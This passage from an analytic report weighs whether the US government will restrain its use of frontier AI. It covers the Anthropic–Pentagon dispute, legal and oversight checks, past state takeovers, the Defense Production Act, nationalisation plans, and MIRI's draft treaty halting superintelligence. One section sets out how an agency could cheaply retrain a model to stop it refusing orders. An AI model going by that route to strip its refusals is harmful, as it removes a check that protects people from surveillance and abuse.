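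The task force watches companies, and nothing reported so far suggests that it will examine how agencies use AI. Michael is one of its leaders and will build the system through which AI companies report breaches and other problems. He also negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that justified blacklisting the company. A company with an embarrassing incident to report may wonder whether he will use the incident against it in the next contract negotiation.

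### Check 1: gains and risks

The Pentagon clearly values wide discretion. Hegseth was willing to lose Claude over two limits, even though he said it had "exquisite capabilities." This does not show that he planned to do what the limits forbade. The risk that other suppliers would then ask for their own limits was reason enough to refuse.

The president has more to gain than the Pentagon from using AI tools in domestic politics. Any president facing a hostile Congress would benefit from knowing what its investigators were about to ask. The risk of misuse will rise when Democrats take control of Congress in January. An individual analyst gains little from misuse and may lose their job. The next president, taking office in 2029, may have more powerful models and different enemies.

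The executive has a strong incentive to keep its discretion and some incentive to use it at home. Confidence in the first claim is high because it rests on the government's own statements and actions. Confidence about the strength of the second incentive is low because nobody outside the government can measure how much these leaders want information about opponents or how much they fear exposure.

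### Check 2: what AI changes

The California case shows that a contract with a supplier is a weak safeguard. The contract limited surveillance, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit. It also could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so if an analyst had broken the rule, the company would probably have learned of it from news reports.

The version of Claude made for national security work records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the system cannot block anything, but an inspector with access to them could look for suspicious uses. Refusals trained into the model are a stronger barrier because they still work after delivery. Since the D.C. Circuit's decision, however, a company that trains its models to refuse military tasks risks losing its defence business.

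AI therefore removes more restraints than it adds, since a model can do work that once required many analysts who might object. Confidence in this conclusion is medium. No one disputes that the supplier cannot see how the government uses its tool, but the public does not know who reviews the risk scores or whether anyone acts on them.

### Check 3: the rules

The U.S. Constitution limits searches, statutes restrict the sharing of tax records and the interception of messages, and Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance. But agencies can still buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Anthropic wanted its contract to cover this gap, which the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would leave open.

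Congress had not closed that gap by early December. The rules prohibit the worst abuses but permit much of the bulk analysis that would worry an ordinary citizen. Confidence in this finding is high because the main texts are public, although a secret legal opinion could make the rules weaker than they look.

### Check 4: the record

The Church Committee found that US intelligence agencies had repeatedly spied on lawful political activity. In more relevant recent cases, tax and health officials gave people's records to immigration enforcement in ways that were improper or probably illegal. The government already held those records for other purposes, as it does much of the data it could give a frontier model.

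However, the FBI's counted searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell sharply under pressure from a court and Congress. American agencies can therefore change their behaviour, at least for searches that they log and others audit.

Based on this record, the government would probably put frontier models to new domestic uses, most likely starting with immigration enforcement. Confidence is medium to high for such uses in general, but low for secret spying on political opponents, because the best-documented cases are about 50 years old and came before most of today's oversight.

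### Check 5: detection and power to stop misuse

Judge Lin suspended the ban on Anthropic just 17 days after the company sued, which shows that a court can quickly restrain this government even when it invokes national security. But Anthropic knew about the ban because the president had announced it on social media, and the company had billions of dollars at stake and could afford to sue. A journalist whose messages a model had summarised would probably not know that it had happened.

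Courts are also more cautious about overruling the government in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, it weighed one company's financial loss against "judicial management" of military AI "during an active military conflict". It might give similar weight to the government's needs in a surveillance case.

Other overseers have been weakened or denied some information. The privacy board's latest report on Section 702 listed only one member, and the government missed its deadline for publishing the surveillance court's critical ruling. Congress may provide more oversight from January. Outsiders can stop an open abuse fairly quickly, but they would probably take years to discover a secret one. Confidence is medium because inspectors with security clearances may be doing useful work that the public cannot see.

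### Check 6: removing the limits alone

A president can revoke NSPM-11 or the June order with a signature, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. The dispute with Anthropic shows that the executive can also remove limits in contracts by pressuring suppliers. In her dissent, Henderson described the choice contractors now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether the same reasoning could apply to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills.

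The executive can remove most of the limits that are specific to AI, but not the older laws on searches and privacy, because it cannot repeal the Constitution or a statute. Its lawyers are, however, the first to interpret both. Confidence in this assessment is high.

### The judgement, and what would change it

The second, fifth and sixth checks produce the worst combination of answers. The supplier cannot see how the government uses the model, outsiders would be slow to discover a secret use, and the executive alone can lift most of the AI-specific limits. Good written rules cannot make up for this, because somebody has to notice when an agency breaks them.

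The US government is therefore unlikely to limit its use of frontier models to defence, foreign intelligence and testing over the next ten years. The most likely expansion is into uses its lawyers consider legal, such as analysing purchased data or helping to find people for deportation. Confidence in this forecast is medium. Secret use against political opponents is less likely in any one year, but there is too little evidence to give a useful numerical estimate.

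An inspector general's report or a court filing that showed an agency running a model over Americans' messages without legal authority would make the judgement much less favourable. So would a legal opinion that redefined "unlawful surveillance" to exclude whatever a model reads before a person does. Blacklisting more suppliers that keep similar limits would have a smaller effect, because it would again show that the government wants discretion but not how it uses it.

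The strongest evidence of restraint would be a statute requiring a warrant to search purchased data about Americans, together with an outside body that could read complete logs of how agencies use AI. Several years of published audits that also covered unlogged uses would justify more trust, especially if they spanned a change of president. A victory for Anthropic before the full D.C. Circuit would help a little by making it safer for suppliers to refuse. An official assurance that the government has no interest in watching Americans would change almost nothing, because officials could easily give one and the next administration could ignore it.

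## Judging proposals to seize, nationalise or halt AI

Private companies still own the frontier models that the US government uses, and one of these companies has sued the government. Several proposals in 2026 would have the state own the companies, seize their models, or stop everyone from building more powerful ones. Earlier takeovers give some idea of what governments do with systems after taking control of them.

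### Railways, telephones and radio

In December 1917, with war supplies stuck on congested lines, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railways. Three months later, Congress required the government to pay the owners roughly what they had earned before the takeover and to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. William McAdoo, the official in charge, later asked for five more years, and railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress agreed to neither, and the owners got their lines back on 1 March 1920.

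Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had long wanted the Post Office to own the telephone system. He ran it from August 1918, raised long-distance rates, and gave it back a year later because Congress had voted to end his control. The navy, which had taken over radio stations in 1917, asked for a permanent monopoly on radio, but a House committee shelved the bill to grant it one.

In all three cases the officials in charge wanted to keep what they held, and Congress stopped them. Congress had help from rich, organised owners who expected their property back, and from voters who disliked paying higher rates. An AI company's shareholders might be just as organised. But a government that returned an AI company, unlike one that returned a railway, could keep a copy of what it gave back, in this case the model's weights, possibly without the owners knowing.

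### A website and a phone network run by the FBI

In February 2015 the FBI seized the server of Playpen, a hidden website whose users shared images of child sexual abuse. Agents kept the site running for 13 days before closing it. Under a judge's warrant, they sent software to visitors' computers to reveal their internet addresses. According to evidence in court, this one warrant led to searches of more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. By 2017 the FBI had reported at least 350 arrests in the United States and had identified or rescued 55 American children.

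Agents used Playpen to catch its users, and stopped after 13 of the 30 days that the warrant allowed. But during that time the government ran a site with images that anyone else would commit a serious crime by distributing. Several courts found that the judge had no power to authorise searches outside her district, though most let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. In December 2016 a change to the federal rules allowed judges to issue such warrants.

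The FBI secretly ran Anom, an encrypted phone network that it had not seized, until June 2021. Criminals bought more than 12,000 of the phones, which sent the police a copy of every message. The FBI collected 27 million messages, and police around the world made more than 800 arrests. The FBI did not read messages from the 15 or so phones in the United States, and left Australian police to check those for threats to life. Another country hosted the server and passed the messages on to the FBI under a court order that expired the day before the FBI revealed the operation. The arrangement kept Americans' messages away from FBI agents, but also let the agents collect other messages that would have been harder to collect lawfully in the United States.

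Both cases are fairly good evidence that an agency can run such a system for a narrow purpose and then shut it down. But both operations were meant to end in arrests, so officials knew they would have to defend their methods in open court. A security service that used a model to read the opposition's messages would not expect to defend its methods at a trial.

### When the police keep what they seize

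Civil forfeiture lets American police take property they suspect is linked to crime, often without a conviction. State laws determine how much of the proceeds the police keep, from nothing to everything, so researchers can compare how police behave under different rules.

Brent Mast, Bruce Benson and David Rasmussen (2000) found that where police could keep seized assets, the drug arrest rate was about 18 per cent higher and drug arrests' share of all arrests about 20 per cent higher. States that let police keep the assets may also favour drug policing for other reasons, so these figures may overstate the effect. Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson (2007) found that local governments offset part of the police's gain from seizures by cutting their budgets. Police responded to what they gained after those cuts rather than to the share set by statute.

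Michael Makowsky, Thomas Stratmann and Alexander Tabarrok (2019) found that when local budget deficits grew, drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people rose, along with the related seizures, in places where officials could easily keep the proceeds. Drug arrests of white people did not follow this pattern. A 2019 study by Brian Kelly for the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against forfeiture, found that a rise of one percentage point in local unemployment was associated with roughly 9 per cent more seizures under a federal programme that shares the proceeds with local police.

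That programme also lets police get around strict state laws. Jefferson Holcomb, Tomislav Kovandzic and Marian Williams (2011) found that agencies received more money from it in states that made forfeiture harder or less profitable.

Most of these effects are moderate, and AI models differ from cash. But the studies suggest that if a law orders an agency to confiscate dangerous models and lets it use them, the agency has a reason to find more violations. The law could instead require the agency to destroy the models in front of an outside inspector.

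### Legal ways to take control of AI in the United States

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law passed in 1950, against Anthropic. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how administrations of both parties stretched the definition of national defence to turn this wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention, an example of what this report calls function creep.

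Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between the powers the act gives the government. The government can require a company to fill its orders before other customers' for a product the company already sells, and it does this regularly. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and "allocate" materials, services and facilities on conditions the president thinks necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it. A separate part of the act lets the government demand information, and President Joe Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

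Whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits depends on what counts as a new product. The government could have argued that Claude without contractual restrictions was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such service to anyone, and the act does not clearly let the government demand a product a company does not make. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. An order to retrain Claude not to refuse would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It would also raise the unsettled question of whether training a model is protected speech.

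But Hegseth would not have needed to win in court if the threat alone had made Anthropic give in. Anthropic did not give in, and the administration apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare.

None of these powers gives the state ownership. The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense explains. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

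The rest of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from October to November 2025. That December, Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill to modernise the act (the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). Anyone who plans to use the act should first check that it is in force.

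If Congress authorised a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation" for the private property it took. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the government would owe compensation for taking half a company's stock, just as it would for taking all of it, even if it called the seizure a tax. The Supreme Court has held that requiring a landlord to allow a cable box on a roof was a taking.

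Having to compensate the owners makes a takeover expensive, and Congress would have to vote for the money. But compensation protects the owners, not the people whose messages the government might later use the model to read. The Fifth Amendment's compensation rule does not limit how the government uses what it has bought once it has paid.

### Control without confiscation

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any government confiscating a frontier model. The nearest case is the June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not give the government a copy of either. Export-control law fits model weights best, according to Lawfare, but a control on weights alone would apply mainly to the company's own foreign employees and not to its customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

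The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages of state control. Governments first demand information and tests, then require permission for some releases, and then bring the companies into military and intelligence work. Full nationalisation is a last resort if those stages fail or there is a crisis. The article judges that the United States is not close to that point, although a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The article also cites reports that the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. If those reports are right, the agency was using the model for its normal work of foreign intelligence.

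China has more power over its companies, so it has less need to seize them. It can steer them through data rules, model registration, state contracts and access to computing power. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the companies useful.

This gradual route may restrain the government less than open nationalisation would, because it needs no compensation and often no vote in Congress. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the executive branch would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". No statute defines what counts as cooperation, so a company that refused an abusive request could not be sure it would avoid those controls.

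### The case for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose nationalising the two companies only if they fail financially. (This is Nathan Sanders, not Senator Bernie Sanders.) Each company's research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, while its data centres would operate like public water or electricity utilities, often under local or regional ownership. They argue that public models could be open, carry no advertising, and use only properly licensed training data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

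Schneier and Sanders assume that Congress would oversee the new agencies better than investors oversee the companies, which may be true of prices and safety. They do not discuss what would stop the police, the army or the security services from using a model the state already owned. National laboratories are a mixed precedent, since the best known, Los Alamos and Livermore, design nuclear weapons. Local ownership of data centres would help if local owners could refuse a federal request, but many towns could not keep their licence-plate data out of immigration enforcement.

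Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, without waiting for them to fail. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says that a 5 per cent dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If courts agreed with Somin that this was a taking, the government would owe the owners about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year.

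In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants the government to steer the companies as well as receive money from them. The government would have as many board seats as the other owners, and a seven-member commission would cast its votes. The president would nominate the commission's members from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.

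Those rules would keep a president from simply appointing friends, at least while another party controlled Congress. A president whose party controlled it could still get four sympathetic members, a majority. According to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. One member would represent privacy interests, but the summary includes no limit on how government agencies may use the companies' models.

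The bill therefore guards against misuse by the companies' owners but largely relies on the government not to misuse AI itself. In a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, the commission could use its votes to support the company's limits or remove them. Someone who likes the bill because of its current sponsor might feel differently about the commission under a president they distrust.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants to take the AI companies without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act as leverage. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in his newsletter, Forever Wars, explains how this might work. The companies call AI essential to national security, so when they ask for a bailout, the government could agree and set contract terms close to confiscation. Creative lawyers could stretch the act, Congress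 could restore the lapsed power to requisition property, and the military could take operational control of the data centres while the owners sued. The essay also suggests threatening to add judges to the Supreme Court so that it abandons *Youngstown*.

Ackerman objects to a few billionaires controlling a technology that is becoming embedded in the security state. But his plan would put the military in charge of the data centres and weaken the courts that might later restrain it. He hopes a democratic left would use these powers to move the industry away from surveillance. The next government would inherit them without sharing that aim. Of the three plans for public ownership, his relies most on the goodwill of whoever holds office.

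### The case against it

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects state ownership to lead to censorship, surveillance and favours for well-connected companies. It points to the government's special stake in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to keep open an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials might likewise use a minority stake in an AI company to influence what its chatbot tells people about the president.

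In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) worry about conflicts of interest. A regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, and a purchasing office may favour a company the government partly owns. They also ask whether a stake could give the government a new way to get people's data without a warrant. People tell chatbots about their health, money and politics, so a security service might find records of those conversations more useful than the model itself.

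These writers doubt that a government would refrain, and the record supports them. But they rely too much on private ownership as a protection. R Street's own examples include the Federal Communications Commission threatening the licences of broadcasters that the state does not own. The telegraph companies that handed over messages in Operation SHAMROCK were private, and so are the brokers that sell location data to agencies. Private ownership means the government has to ask, pay or threaten a company, which helps only if the company is willing to refuse and can withstand the consequences.

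Huddleston and DeHaven also want safeguards on the government's own use of data and AI. This part of their argument matters most for restraint, because the government can misuse a model whether it owns or rents it. Opponents of nationalisation who object only to government ownership leave in place the contracts and pressure the government can already use.

### One project or several

A government might also merge the leading companies' work into a single national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with keeping several projects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

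Merging the projects would reduce racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. With all the chips in one project, the United States might build a bigger lead that would let it slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large official project could become bureaucratic and less inventive.

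The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project could have government protection and fewer systems to defend, but it would attract more determined spies. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no rivals able to examine its models or expose malpractice, and it would work more closely with the president. The government could try to compensate by letting companies sell access to the models or by limiting what the project may do. Forethought argues that such rules would be easier to reverse than competition, because a company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling its best models. It also asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power". Its best guess is that merging AI projects into one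 would probably do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain.

Having several AI projects may do more to expose abuse than to prevent it. Suppose a government asks five companies to help it misuse AI, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing and a 20 per cent chance of telling the public. All five refuse only 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5), so the government can usually find one that agrees. But at least one company tells the public 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if there is only one company. A government that expects this may approach only the most obedient company, gaining the advantages of a single project without merging any.

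### A halt that binds states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, and wants an international treaty against building it. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* illustrates what MIRI's proposed treaty could contain. Each state would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop everyone under its jurisdiction from building it, so the ban would apply to armies and intelligence agencies as well as companies.

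The draft sets its main limit in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, or 20 times the main limit. States would have to report training runs above 10^22 in advance to a new international agency, which could monitor and pause them.

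States would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the work to check what the chips had been doing. If they could not establish this, the chips would have to be switched off. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, and 10,000 would take 28 hours.

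A 15-member council would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and a majority of the 15 members could order an inspection of a suspected site. The host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials who exposed a violation would have a right to protection from retaliation, and other states would have to offer them asylum. As a last resort, states could sabotage, seize or bomb a project that broke the ban.

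Some of the draft's wording would still let governments protect their own agencies from checks. The inspected state has to approve the inspectors, so it could delay a visit by objecting to them, although the draft calls for lists of approved inspectors to be ready in advance. The inspecting agency may also adapt its checks to a site's sensitivity for national security. This is a reasonable way to protect military secrets, but a defence ministry could use it to argue for weaker checks on the chips that most need checking.

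### Why some proposals exempted an official project

Some earlier plans for a halt let one official body continue developing AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop advanced AI under international control while its member states banned everyone else from doing so. The exemption would let safety research on powerful models continue and let members share the benefits. It might also make a ban easier for governments to accept, since they would not have to give up the technology entirely.

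But if such systems are banned because nobody knows how to control them, the exemption does not solve the problem, since an uncontrollable model is just as dangerous in an official laboratory as in a private one. The exemption also relies on the member states not using the consortium's models for their own purposes, although those models would be the most powerful in the world and nobody else would have anything similar to check them with.

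MIRI's draft also has exceptions, but they are for types of work rather than for a favoured builder. Two-thirds of the council could allow larger training runs for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, if the agency's head considered them safe. Governments could still abuse this by describing a military project as medical research, though they would need ten council votes and would remain under inspection.

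### Would an agency break the ban in secret?

The obvious objection is that a state would sign the treaty and let one of its agencies continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. The agency could justify this by assuming that rivals were doing the same. With 10,000 unregistered chips, it could finish a forbidden training run within days, perhaps before anyone had enough evidence to request an inspection.

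The reply is that a ban on building superintelligence differs from a ban on spying or germ weapons, because breaking it could kill the people who broke it. A security service gains from secretly reading the opposition's messages, but leaders who believe that nobody could control a superintelligence would gain nothing by building one, even if no inspector ever found out. They would therefore have a reason to comply even if they were dishonest and did not care about the treaty.

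This is a good argument, but it depends on everyone with enough chips sharing the belief. In the earlier example, controlling the system is worth 100 and losing control is worth −1,000. Leaving aside rivals and penalties, an agency expects to gain from building it only if it puts the chance of losing control below about 9 per cent (100/1,100). Suppose the real chance is 30 per cent, but each of ten agencies around the world has an independent 5 per cent chance of estimating it at less than 9 per cent. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is then about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for all of them because any one can act alone.

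Self-interest therefore makes inspection easier, but inspection is still needed. If most governments fear the system, they will want to help catch the few that don't, and a government's own staff will have a reason to report a secret project.

Fear of superintelligence also gives an agency no reason to give up less powerful models. A model trained with ten times the permitted computing power might be much better at finding dissidents without seeming likely to escape anyone's control, so an agency might break the ban to get one.

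A government might not need to break the ban, because the draft limits training more than use. A security service could keep running models it already had, and could retrain them with up to 10^22 operations without telling anyone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. The service could therefore train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, which is probably far more than it would need to stop the model refusing orders.

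Enforcing a halt would also give governments new tools. The draft suggests monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do the banned research, and placing auditors in organisations that might still be doing it. A list of where these scientists live and work could help find a secret laboratory, but a government could also use it to watch scientists who criticise its policies. A law that created such a list should specify who may search it, require a copy of the search log to be kept outside the agency that holds the list, and set a date for deleting the names.
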